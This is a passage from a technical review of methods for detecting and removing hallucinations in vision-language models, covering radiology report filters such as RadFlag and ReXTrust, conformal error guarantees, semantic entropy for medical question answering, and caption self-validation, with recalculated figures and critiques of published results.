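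Nearly three quarters of MedVersa's false sentences pass the check, and a cleaned report still contains 1.8 false sentences on average. RadFlag can point a radiologist to some sentences that are probably wrong, but the remaining text needs checking just as much.

The labels are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 decided which sentences were true by comparing them with the radiologist's report. It agreed with clinicians on 84% of the 547 sentences that they also labelled. GPT-4 called 221 of those sentences unsupported, but the clinicians judged 42 of the 221 to be supported. If GPT-4 made errors at the same rates on the flagged MedVersa sentences, about 63% of the flags would be right instead of 73%. The true figure could be even lower because GPT-4 also computed the support scores and may have made the same mistake in both roles, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

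### Tubes, bones and lungs

The check worked very differently for different kinds of finding. These are the MedVersa results with a limit of 5%:

| Finding | True sentences | False sentences | Catch rate | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 202 | 123 | 20% | 93% |
| Pleura (lining of the lungs) | 334 | 72 | 13% | 98% |
| Heart and central chest | 230 | 134 | 25% | 94% |
| Bones and joints | 50 | 11 | 64% | 100% |
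| Tubes and other devices | 42 | 141 | 38% | 79% |
| Other | 48 | 41 | 46% | 81% |

(The published breakdown appears to swap the headings for accepted true and accepted false sentences. The totals match the overall counts only if they trade places.)

Of the 63 sentences about devices that RadFlag flagged in MedVersa's reports, 54 were false. Zhang and colleagues describe this performance as strong, but 77% of all MedVersa's sentences about devices were false, so even random flags would usually be right. The filter also flagged 21% of the true sentences about devices, more than three times the overall rate. The 5% limit allows this because it applies to the average over all sentences. Removing true sentences about devices could be dangerous, since one might report a misplaced breathing tube.

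The low catch rate for the pleura may partly reflect the rule about silence. Many sentences in this group probably deny an effusion or a pneumothorax, and samples that don't mention these conditions count as support for the denial. The authors suggest separate thresholds for each kind of finding, which might help, but 11 false sentences about bones would be too few to set one reliably.

### How complete the remaining report is

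To measure how deleting sentences affects whole reports, RadFlag uses RadGraph, a tool that extracts clinical terms and the relations between them. RadGraph precision is the share of terms in the generated report that also appear in the radiologist's report. RadGraph recall is the share of the radiologist's terms that also appear in the generated report, so it roughly measures coverage.

Deleting the flagged sentences raised precision from 37.9% to 39.5% for MedVersa and from 30.8% to 34.4% for RaDialog. Recall, the share of the radiologist's terms that the reports matched, was already low and fell from 27.5% to 25.6% for MedVersa and from 24.1% to 22.1% for RaDialog. These relative drops of 7% and 8% are close to the shares of true sentences that were deleted.

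RadCliQ, a combined quality score, barely changed for RaDialog and got worse for MedVersa. Part of the decline came from reports that were left empty because the filter had flagged every sentence. Zhang and colleagues say deletion had a minor overall effect because the filter flagged few sentences and some of those were true.

Checking sentences against the image can still remove true findings. *CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) compared the claims in generated reports with the output of an image classifier, then used a language model to rewrite the reports without the unsupported claims. On 4,145 images, precision for pneumothorax in reports from MedGemma-4B rose from 8.5% to 34.9%, but recall fell from 31.7% to 14.9%, or from 32 to 15 of the 101 images that showed a pneumothorax.

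The headline figure in *CheXPoT*, average recall over all labels, rose from 28.5% to 52.4% despite this loss. It rose because one of the labels is "No Finding", which applies to more than half of the cases, and removing abnormalities from a report makes it more likely to match that label. The published figures imply that recall for the twelve labels that describe abnormalities fell from about 33% to 21%.

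### Withholding whole reports

RadFlag can also withhold a report if it flags several sentences, so that a radiologist writes it from scratch. With a limit of two flags, it withheld 57 of MedVersa's 208 reports and released the other 73%. The withheld reports contained 4.2 hallucinations on average, compared with 1.9 in the released ones. With a limit of four flags, it withheld only 11 reports, which averaged 7.8 hallucinations. Scores based on MedVersa's own token probabilities separated the reports less well. The 54 reports withheld based on average entropy, a measure of how spread out these probabilities are, contained 3.2 hallucinations on average, compared with 2.5 in the rest.

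The separation was weaker for RaDialog, at 3.6 hallucinations against 2.7. Its withheld reports also had higher RadGraph recall than the accepted ones, 26.2% against 23.2%. A report with more sentences is more likely both to mention a real abnormality and to receive two flags, so counting flags may penalise thorough reports. Using the share of flagged sentences instead might avoid this.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, score the uncertainty of the whole report directly. They compare it with ten samples using GREEN, an automatic measure that counts matching findings and errors, and average the disagreement. Withholding the most uncertain 20% of RaDialog's reports raised the average GREEN score of the rest, measured against the radiologists' reports, by 10%. The gain was 9.2% for a second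 generator.

This uncertainty score tracks false content better than missing content. For RaDialog, its correlation with RadGraph precision was −0.34, but with recall it was only −0.20. The score was also much less informative for pneumothorax, which can be an emergency. Among reports on patients with the condition, its correlation with GREEN was −0.08, compared with −0.53 overall. The authors suspect this is because pneumothorax was rare in the training data, where about 1% of cases were positive.

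### Counting shared clinical terms

For single sentences, Wang and colleagues avoid a language model as the checker. RadGraph extracts the clinical terms from the sentence, each with a label such as "definitely present" or "definitely absent". If $V_s$ is the set of labelled terms in the sentence and $V_t$ the set in sample $t$, the uncertainty over $T$ samples is

$$U(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{|V_s \cap V_t|}{|V_s|}\right).$$

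If a sentence has four labelled terms and a sample contains three of them, the sentence gets an uncertainty of 0.25 for that sample. This is cheaper than calling GPT-4, but it raises a sentence's uncertainty when a sample simply omits a term, which RadFlag was built to avoid. In one of the authors' examples, "No pulmonary edema is seen" has an uncertainty of 0.7, while a sentence denying effusion and pneumothorax has 0.1, probably because most samples mentioned effusion and pneumothorax but left out edema (fluid in the lungs).

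The most uncertain sentence in a RaDialog report was also the least precise in 82.9% of cases, but the least uncertain sentence was the most precise in only 59.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that some hallucinations recur so consistently that their method misses them. They also state that it does not account for omissions. Performance stopped improving after about seven samples.

### Reading the generator's internal states

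If researchers have access to the generator, they can train a detector on its internal states. In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar (2024) trained a small network to predict whether a finding was false, using the vectors that MedVersa computes for each token at its 16th layer. They trained it on 1,923 X-ray studies and tested it on 424 studies of other patients.

ReXTrust reached an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.800 for RadFlag and 0.736 for entropy. A weighted average of ReXTrust and RadFlag scored 0.882, so adding the comparison samples improved only slightly on using internal states alone. ReXTrust does not need ten extra reports per image, but it does need labelled training data and access to the model's internal states. It was relatively weak on pneumothorax, with an F1 score of 0.62 even on findings where it was confident.

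A detector of this kind may also fail on reports from a generator it wasn't trained on. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of ReXTrust on reports from MAIRA-2, Microsoft's report generator, and tested it on reports from CheXagent-8B. It flagged no sentences, and its AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance.

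Their own verifier is a small language model that reads the report and the clinical context, such as the reason for the scan, but not the image. It scored 0.83 to 0.84 on MAIRA-2 reports and 0.73 to 0.75 on CheXagent-8B reports, so many false sentences can apparently be recognised from the text alone. Such a verifier could learn that a generator often invents a certain finding, which repeated samples from the same generator would not reveal. But without the image, it cannot tell when an unusual finding is really present.

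### Guarantees about the false claims that remain

RadFlag limits how many true sentences are removed, but not how many false ones remain. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents ConfLVLM, which guarantees a limit on the errors that remain. It splits a response into claims, scores each against the image and deletes the low-scoring ones. The user chooses how much error a response may contain and how often responses may exceed that amount.

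For each labelled calibration response, ConfLVLM finds the lowest threshold that would have removed enough errors. To keep 90% of future responses within the error tolerance, it uses a threshold that would have been high enough for about 90% of the calibration responses. An empty response counts as error-free, and the paper acknowledges that it does not address omissions.

The loss of true claims is clearest in their test on everyday photographs. They report that ConfLVLM reduced the error rate of LLaVA-1.5 from 87.8% to 10.0% with a catch rate of 95.3%. The 87.8% is the share of responses with at least one error, although the abstract describes it as an error rate of claims. The F1 score was 0.504, with false claims as the positive class, which implies that only about 34% of the deleted claims were false. Judging by a baseline that deleted claims at random, roughly a third of all claims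 were false. ConfLVLM therefore deleted around 90% of LLaVA-1.5's claims, and deleted true claims almost as often as false ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives a loss of more than 80% of the true claims.

ConfLVLM also met its targets on MAIRA-2's reports for 500 chest X-rays. Each contradiction of the radiologist's report added three penalty points, each implausible addition two, and each plausible addition one. Allowing three points per report instead of none cut the share of withheld reports by more than half. The median unfiltered report had seven points, so even the three-point limit required heavy deletion.

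A user might prefer a limit on the share of false claims among those kept. Standard conformal risk control cannot guarantee this, because deleting more claims can raise that share. If a report keeps two true claims and one false one, a third of its claims are false, and removing a true claim raises this to half. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method's guarantee can fail by an arbitrarily large margin for such losses. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) uses a more conservative bound, which in tests on photographs and documents guaranteed that at least 83% of the kept claims are true on average. It replaces the comparison samples with the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a claim is true. Its guarantee also counts an empty response as free of error.

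### When the reference report is wrong

All these radiology results use the radiologist's report as the ground truth. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) instead had radiologists judge reports against the images, counting only errors in clinically relevant findings. The radiologists accepted 39% of 970 generated reports and rejected 30 of the 97 original reports. When an original report omits a finding, scoring against that report counts a correct description of the finding as a hallucination and credits a filter for deleting it.

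Automatic scores varied widely in how well they agreed with the radiologists. The correlation was 0.70 for GREEN, 0.48 for RadCliQ and 0.37 for a combined RadGraph score. For CheXbert, which reduces a report to 14 conditions, it was −0.13 and not statistically significant. These results support Wang and colleagues' choice of GREEN. They cast doubt on the evaluation in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), which describes a method for withholding whole reports based on the similarity of several samples and uses CheXbert to decide which reports are correct.

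A conformal guarantee holds only for the loss used in calibration. Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested this with methods designed to return several reports, at least one of which is acceptable. They calibrated two of these methods with CheXbert for a success rate of 70%, then measured success using the radiologists' judgements. One method fell slightly short, at 67% to 68%, with about five reports per patient. The other reached 75% to 76%, but only by returning nearly all of the ten available reports.

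## Withholding answers: semantic entropy on radiology questions

When a filter removes a sentence from an X-ray report, the rest of the report remains. But when a doctor asks a VLM which organ a scan shows, the answer is only a word or two, so the system can only give it or withhold it. The doctor can at least see that an answer is missing, unlike when a filter deletes a sentence from a report.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

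*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a score for deciding which answers of a text-only model to withhold. The score is meant to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one.

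Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread across different meanings. A program first groups the answers by meaning, placing two in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Computing entropy over exact wordings instead would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers and so overstate the model's uncertainty.

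For models that return only text, Farquhar and colleagues propose discrete semantic entropy, which uses the share $p_i$ of the sampled answers that fall into group $i$. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, applied this version to radiology with base-10 logarithms:

$$\text{DSE} = -\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i.$$

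Here are three ways in which ten answers might split:

| Group sizes | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.097 + 0.2 × 0.699 | 0.217 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 0.4 × 0.398 + 0.3 × 0.523 + 0.3 × 0.523 | 0.473 |

Wienholt and colleagues do not normalise semantic entropy, so its maximum depends on the number of sampled answers. With the base-10 logarithms they use, the maximum is 1 for ten answers and 1.18 for 15. Natural logarithms would make every value 2.3 times as large, so a threshold means little unless the base and the number of samples are also given.

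Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 79.0% for semantic entropy and 69.1% for entropy over wordings across 30 combinations of text model and task. The discrete version performed about as well as the full one. Some of the remaining mistakes came from how the program grouped answers by meaning. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different meanings and therefore classed the model as unsure. They also state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

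### One score for the answer or one for each statement

Semantic entropy gives each question a score that doesn't depend on which answer the system would return. With groups of 8 and 2, the entropy is 0.217 whether the main response agrees with the eight or with the two. A support score would be 80% in the first case and 20% in the second.

A single number is also hard to use for a longer text. Two runs of a biography may differ because one describes the person's family and the other their profession, and that difference doesn't show whether either is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This takes more model calls than comparing whole texts, but a true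 claim no longer loses support because other runs left it out, since every new answer responds to a question about that claim.

Answers about medical images can have the same problem if they contain several phrases. In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that one response can contain both true and false phrases, and that a score for the whole response cannot locate the false ones. The radiology questions below mostly have short answers, for which one score is enough.

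### 706 questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Wienholt and colleagues (*European Radiology*, February 2026) used two public datasets. VQA-Med 2019 has 500 images from a teaching archive, with 125 questions on each of four topics: scan type, imaging plane, organ and abnormality. The other has 206 images from routine examinations at a hospital, each with a diagnosis that four radiologists agreed on.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered every question once at temperature 0.1 and 15 times at temperature 1.0. A medical student judged whether the low-temperature answer, used as the main response, was correct, and two radiologists decided the uncertain cases. Each model also grouped its own 15 samples. The researchers then withheld answers with an entropy above 0.6 or, more strictly, above 0.3. They chose these thresholds because they are about half and a quarter of the maximum entropy.

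Converted to counts, the results are:

| Model | Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Retention | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 706 | 365 | 341 | 51.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 | 329 | 170 | 65.9% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 | 255 | 79 | 76.3% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 706 | 387 | 319 | 54.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 | 378 | 248 | 60.4% | 98% | 22% |
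| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 | 341 | 158 | 68.3% | 88% | 50% |

Retention and catch rate refer to whole answers here. Two of the accuracies differ from the published ones. The paper gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at the stricter threshold, but it also reports a gain of 13.5 points, and its results for the two datasets add up to 341 correct answers out of 499, or 68.3%. The published figure probably has two digits swapped. Similarly, GPT-4o's accuracy at the 0.6 threshold should be 65.9% instead of 62.9%.

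At the stricter threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by almost 25 percentage points. Withholding removed 262 of its 341 wrong answers and 110 of its 365 right ones, which cut the answer rate to 47%. Nearly one in four of the remaining answers was wrong. For GPT-4.1, the same threshold removed 161 wrong answers and 46 right ones, and almost a third of the remaining answers were wrong.

### Why the same threshold treats the models differently

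GPT-4.1's answers vary less from sample to sample, so fewer questions exceed any given entropy threshold. Wienholt and colleagues cannot say what causes this, because OpenAI does not disclose enough about the models. They advise calibrating the threshold for each model.

GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.6 and GPT-4.1 at 0.3 each answered 499 questions. At these thresholds, the filter withheld half of the wrong answers from each model and kept about 90% of the right ones. Entropy therefore seems to separate right from wrong answers about equally well for the two models, and most of the apparent difference between them comes from where the threshold falls.

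The thresholds are also looser than they look. Two equal groups have an entropy of $\log_{10} 2 = 0.301$, so a limit of 0.3 accepts almost any question whose answers fall into only two groups. With 15 answers, a split of 9 and 6 passes at 0.292, and only a split of 8 and 7 fails, by less than 0.0001. With three groups, at least 12 answers must be in the same group to pass this limit. The limit of 0.6 accepts even four groups of 4, 4, 4 and 3, which have an entropy of 0.599.

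The 79 wrong answers from GPT-4o and 158 from GPT-4.1 that remained after filtering had low entropy, but some may come from questions on which the samples were clearly divided. Others were errors repeated across samples. In one published example, GPT-4o wrongly answered "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of 0, so no entropy threshold could have caught it.

### Most of the gain comes from easier questions

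The filter did not withhold all types of question equally often. The table shows how many main responses were right before filtering and how many were right among those that passed the 0.3 threshold:

| Question | GPT-4o: all | GPT-4o: answered | GPT-4.1: all | GPT-4.1: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 102 of 125 | 96 of 114 | 104 of 125 | 98 of 115 |
| Imaging plane | 89 of 125 | 83 of 105 | 95 of 125 | 91 of 117 |
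| Organ | 87 of 125 | 58 of 75 | 101 of 125 | 92 of 110 |
| Abnormality | 17 of 125 | 4 of 11 | 16 of 125 | 3 of 31 |
| Diagnosis (hospital images) | 70 of 206 | 14 of 29 | 71 of 206 | 57 of 126 |

GPT-4o rarely answered questions about abnormalities correctly, and the filter withheld 114 of the model's 125 answers to them. Even if accuracy on each type of question had stayed the same, this change in the mix of questions answered would have raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 52% to 69%. About 70% of its gain therefore came from answering easier types of question, as did a similar share of GPT-4.1's.

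A system could get comparable results with a much simpler rule, by answering every question about scan type, plane and organ and refusing all others. It would be right on 74% of 375 questions with GPT-4o and 80% with GPT-4.1, and would need only one call per question. But doctors don't need a VLM to identify the type of scan or the organ, so the useful questions are the 331 about abnormalities and diagnoses. GPT-4o answered 87 of these correctly before filtering. Filtering left 18 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. For GPT-4.1, filtering left 60 of its 87 correct answers and 97 wrong ones, and its accuracy on abnormalities alone fell from 13% to 10%.

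According to the abstract, the method "enables reliable hallucination detection". The discussion is more cautious, describing the work as a proof of concept, especially for abnormalities. It calls the results a best case because people had already picked the most informative slice from each three-dimensional scan. Whether doctors would trust the remaining answers too much is an open question.

Checking each question cost about $0.72, which is moderate for a hospital. Generating the answers took 15 calls, and grouping them took 210 calls and accounted for $0.61 of the total. The check takes about six seconds if all calls of each kind run in parallel. Farquhar and colleagues reduce the number of grouping calls by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If all 15 answers agree, this takes 28 calls instead of 210.

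### When the question gives away the answer

A VLM can give stable answers because the question makes one answer likely, whatever the image shows. *MIRAGE* removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, still kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Part of this comes from lucky guesses. But a small text-only model, trained on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays, beat both the leading VLMs and radiologists on unseen questions from the same benchmark.

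Training can reward such guesses, just as it can reward naming a sink in any picture of a bathroom. People also tend to ask about visible things, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out, so "yes, there is one" is often a good guess.

Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, tried to remove this influence from the entropy. They use both strong and weak alterations of the image, for different purposes. Checking whether the answers change under only one kind could be unreliable, because strong alterations can destroy the signs of disease and models may ignore weak ones.

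1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1.0. Each time, the program slightly crops, rotates or shifts the image, or changes its brightness or contrast.
2. The model also answers the question with a version of the image that the program has distorted with noise.
3. The program groups all the answers by meaning. It computes the probability of each group $c$ with the original image, $P(c)$, and with the distorted image, $P'(c)$.
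4. It combines the two, using the softmax function to turn the results back into probabilities, and computes the entropy:

$$P_{\text{con}} = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)P - \alpha P'\big), \qquad \text{VASE} = -\sum_c P_{\text{con}}(c)\log P_{\text{con}}(c).$$

The factor $\alpha$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the distorted image affects the score. Suppose the answers for the original image fall into two groups with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the distorted image gives the same probabilities, the score is 0.28 with base-10 logarithms. If it gives 0.3 and 0.7, the score falls to 0.20, because the preference for the larger group now seems to come from the image. Plain entropy is 0.22 in both cases.

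The formula fails in the worst case, when the model would give the same answer to any image. All answers to both images then mean the same thing, so they form one group with probability 1, and the score is 0, which indicates complete certainty.

Liao and colleagues tested two medical models, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med, on 13,121 chest X-ray questions from MIMIC-Diff-VQA and 451 questions about various kinds of scan from VQA-RAD. Their score beat plain entropy in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.5 points of AUROC. The largest gains were on the 200 open-ended questions in VQA-RAD, a small sample. On MIMIC-Diff-VQA, CheXagent's AUROC rose from 86.5% to 87.8%. Most of this gain came from contrasting with the distorted image, and the slight alterations alone did not help.

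### Later tests disagree

Three later studies compared the two kinds of entropy on the same 451 questions from VQA-RAD. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, varied the prompts and the method of grouping. Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *VIHD*, each used the two scores as baselines for a method of their own. These are the AUROCs:

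| Study | Model | Plain entropy | Vision-amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | LLaVA-Med | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Gautam and colleagues, default prompt | LLaVA-Med | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| Asadi and colleagues | LLaVA-Med | 58.1% | 57.6% |
| Gautam and colleagues, default prompt | MedGemma-4B | 69.0% | 71.4% |
| Asadi and colleagues | MedGemma-4B | 52.2% | 57.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hulu-4B | 49.5% | 66.2% |
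| Chen and colleagues | Lingshu-7B | 50.9% | 69.6% |

For LLaVA-Med, plain entropy ranges from 58% to 75% across studies, probably in part because the studies label errors differently. Gautam and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with the reference, whereas the others used GREEN, a metric designed for whole reports, and counted any score below 1 as a hallucination. With differences this large between studies, a gain of two or three points within one study is hard to rely on.

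The vision-amplified score helped most in the tests by Chen and colleagues, where plain entropy was no better than chance. They also tested RadFlag's agreement score, which was exactly 50.00% for Hulu-4B on these questions, as happens when a method gives every answer the same score. Perhaps this model's answers hardly varied until the image was disturbed. Chen and colleagues' own method, which hides the 10% of image tokens that receive the most attention instead of adding noise to the whole image, reached 78.2% for the same model.

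Noise may do little because, in three of the four models Asadi and colleagues tested, the probabilities with a noisy image had a correlation of at least 0.995 with those for the real one. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, plain entropy averaged 57.4% and the vision-amplified version 59.6%. Their alternative needs only one answer, with no further sampling, but it does need token probabilities. It multiplies a measure of how uneven the model's confidence is across the tokens by a measure of how much the image changes the answer's probability. This averaged 67.9%, but the unevenness alone reached 67.0%, so the image comparison contributed little here too.

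The number of samples is less of an issue. Plain entropy is always 0 with one sample, so one is not enough. In tests with Qwen2.5-VL, Gautam and colleagues found little improvement beyond 10 to 15 samples, so the 15 that Wienholt and colleagues used were probably enough.

### Yes-or-no questions

Entropy has the smallest range when only two answers are possible. The 0.3 threshold would let through almost every yes-or-no question, since only an 8 to 7 split between the answers exceeds it. According to Chen and colleagues, 64 of the 500 questions in VQA-Med 2019 are yes-or-no questions.

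Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, tested seven VLMs on such questions from three medical datasets. Sampling entropy had an average AUROC of 55.5%. They attribute this low score to "stable wrongness", errors that a model repeats confidently whether or not it has the right image. When they replaced each image with a random one from the same dataset, accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, but the models' average confidence rose from 87% to 90%.

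They also report that about 60% of the answers stayed the same without the image. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated series of yes-or-no answers, each about half yes, would agree about 50% of the time. Whether an answer stays the same is also a poor sign of error, with an AUROC of only 53.8%, since a model can also guess correctly without the image.

It helped to measure how far the balance between yes and no shifts when the image is missing, black, noisy or blurred. A classifier using these shifts and related measurements reached 73.6%. If at most 10% of the answers given may be wrong, a system using sampling entropy can answer 14% of the questions on average, while one using the classifier can answer 50%. But the classifier has the advantage of learning from answers that people have already marked as right or wrong, which entropy does not use. It also needs the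 model's probabilities, and Wu and colleagues claim the result only for yes-or-no questions.

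## Looking at the image again: selecting, merging and repairing captions

Two captions can agree on an object that neither took from the picture, because a captioner builds each caption partly from its own earlier words. A program that compares captions with each other still treats them as separate evidence about the image. The methods in this section query the image again, usually about one object at a time. Some then choose, merge or extend captions instead of only deleting text from them.

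### How earlier words produce agreement

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, measured how much the image contributes to each word of a caption. They computed the model's probabilities for the next token twice, once with the image and once without it, and compared the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}\big(p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

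Here $v$ is the image, $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the caption so far. If the divergence is close to 0, the model's prediction for the next word would be nearly the same without the image.

In 100 captions by LLaVA-v1.5-7B, object words in the first fifth of a caption had a high divergence and were rarely hallucinated. In the rest of the caption, the divergence dropped sharply and the hallucination rate was about ten times as high. Two existing techniques against hallucination, including visual contrastive decoding, kept the divergence somewhat higher but did not stop the decline.

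Five captions of a living room that all begin with a sofa and a television may therefore all mention a coffee table, even if the room has none.

Length alone may not cause the hallucinations in longer responses. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues cropped photographs to about a third of their area and, in a separate test, added two sentences of description to the prompt. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. They suggest that the model runs out of things it recognises but keeps writing to make the description seem complete.

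They also gave three models five different prompts for each image and counted how often each invented object recurred. Counting an object once for each response that mentioned it, an average of 30% of the inventions appeared in only one of the five responses. The other 70% appeared in at least one other response, which a consistency check would count as support.

Counting how many captions mention an object can stop working when the captions are long. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* by having LLaVA-NeXT write 40 detailed captions per image. After the 192nd token, the counts no longer separated invented objects from real ones.

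### The Self-Validation Framework

A one-word answer has no earlier words to depend on. Liu and colleagues use this in their Self-Validation Framework, which needs no extra training:

1. The captioner writes $N$ captions of the image at temperature 0.5.
2. A program finds the objects in each caption by matching words against a list of 80 object types and their synonyms, about 500 nouns in total.
3. The captioner receives the image again, without any caption, and the instruction "Describe any element of the image with only one word or phrase." The probability it gives to each object word is that object's confidence.
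4. The program uses these confidences to produce the final caption, either by choosing one caption or by merging several.

The first strategy, Best-of-N, picks the caption whose objects have the highest average confidence. If caption $i$ mentions $m_i$ objects with confidences $c_1, \dots, c_{m_i}$, its score is

$$f(i) = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} c_j.$$

The second, Filter-then-Aggregate, deletes every sentence that mentions an object with a confidence of 0.01 or less. The captioner then writes a new caption from the remaining sentences of all the candidates.

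Removing the caption from the prompt made the confidences more informative. They separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the probabilities the model had assigned to the same words while writing the caption. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a text matches an image, reached 0.68.

To see how the strategies differ, suppose a street scene contains a bus, a car and a cyclist but no bench, and the model gives "bus" a confidence of 0.30, "car" 0.20, "cyclist" 0.02 and "bench" 0.001.

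| Caption | Objects mentioned | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | bus, car, bench | 0.167 |
| B | bus, car, cyclist | 0.173 |
| C | bus, car | 0.250 |

Best-of-N selects caption C, which doesn't mention the bench but also omits the cyclist. Filter-then-Aggregate deletes the sentence about the bench and can take the mention of the cyclist from caption B. If caption A had been the main response in the Gothenburg pipeline, deletion could not have added the cyclist.

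The cyclist would disappear from the merged caption too if its confidence were 0.008. Confidence can be low even when the model clearly recognises the cyclist, because the instruction asks for only one element and the model may be more likely to name the bus. This probably puts small and distant objects at a disadvantage.

### What the lower CHAIR scores cost

The main results use CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which compares the objects in a caption with the labelled objects in the image. It has two versions:

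$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

A very short caption can get an excellent score on both, so researchers usually report a measure of completeness as well. Liu and colleagues tested 500 photographs from COCO, a public dataset with object labels:

| Model | Method | Average length | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
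|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Ordinary caption | 100.6 | 50.0% | 15.4% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Best of 10 | 98.2 | 28.8% | 7.3% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Filter and merge 3 | 115.2 | 22.8% | 5.3% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary caption | 175.3 | 35.6% | 9.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Best of 10 | 172.8 | 16.6% | 4.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Filter and merge 3 | 156.9 | 8.4% | 3.1% | 70.6% |

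The 65.6% improvement in the paper's abstract is the drop in CHAIR_I from 15.4% to 5.3% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The ablations show that the captions also covered fewer of the labelled objects (lower object recall), even though they got longer and their F1 score rose slightly.

| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Captions with an invented object | Object recall |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled caption | 50.2% | 77.1% |
| Best of 10 | 28.8% | 70.4% |
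| Merge 3, weakest filtering reported | 49.6% | 77.8% |
| Merge 3, threshold 0.01 | 22.8% | 66.7% |

(The text of the ablations calls the first column CHAIR_I, but 28.8% and 22.8% match CHAIR_S in the main results.)

Best-of-N lost about 9% of the real objects that a single caption mentions, and Filter-then-Aggregate lost 13%. This loss doesn't show in the F1 score because precision rose. The published F1 and recall imply that precision went from roughly 73% for a single caption to 84% with Best-of-N and 89% with Filter-then-Aggregate. For Qwen2.5-VL, the F1 score fell. Since its captions contained far fewer hallucinations, the drop must have come from lower recall.

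Merging captions recovered less than one might expect. With the weakest filtering, three captions together mentioned hardly more real objects than one. With the threshold at 0.01, recall was 63.3% with one caption to filter and 66.7% with several, so the extra captions restored about a quarter of the recall lost to filtering. Captions from the same model may mostly mention the same objects, or the model may drop some details when it merges them. A merged caption can also be 15% longer than an ordinary one and still cover fewer objects.

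On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini rated LLaVA's merged captions slightly higher for relevance than its ordinary ones (8.30 against 7.89). But this rating concerns the main subjects of the image, so it would hardly change if merging dropped a distant cyclist from the caption.

The filter had another advantage in this test because it looked for objects from the same list that CHAIR uses. An object outside the list cannot trigger the filter or count as an error. When LLaVA had to find the object words itself, the framework still reduced hallucinations but generally did less well. The merging strategy, however, stayed close to its earlier results.

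### Training on the model's own contradictions

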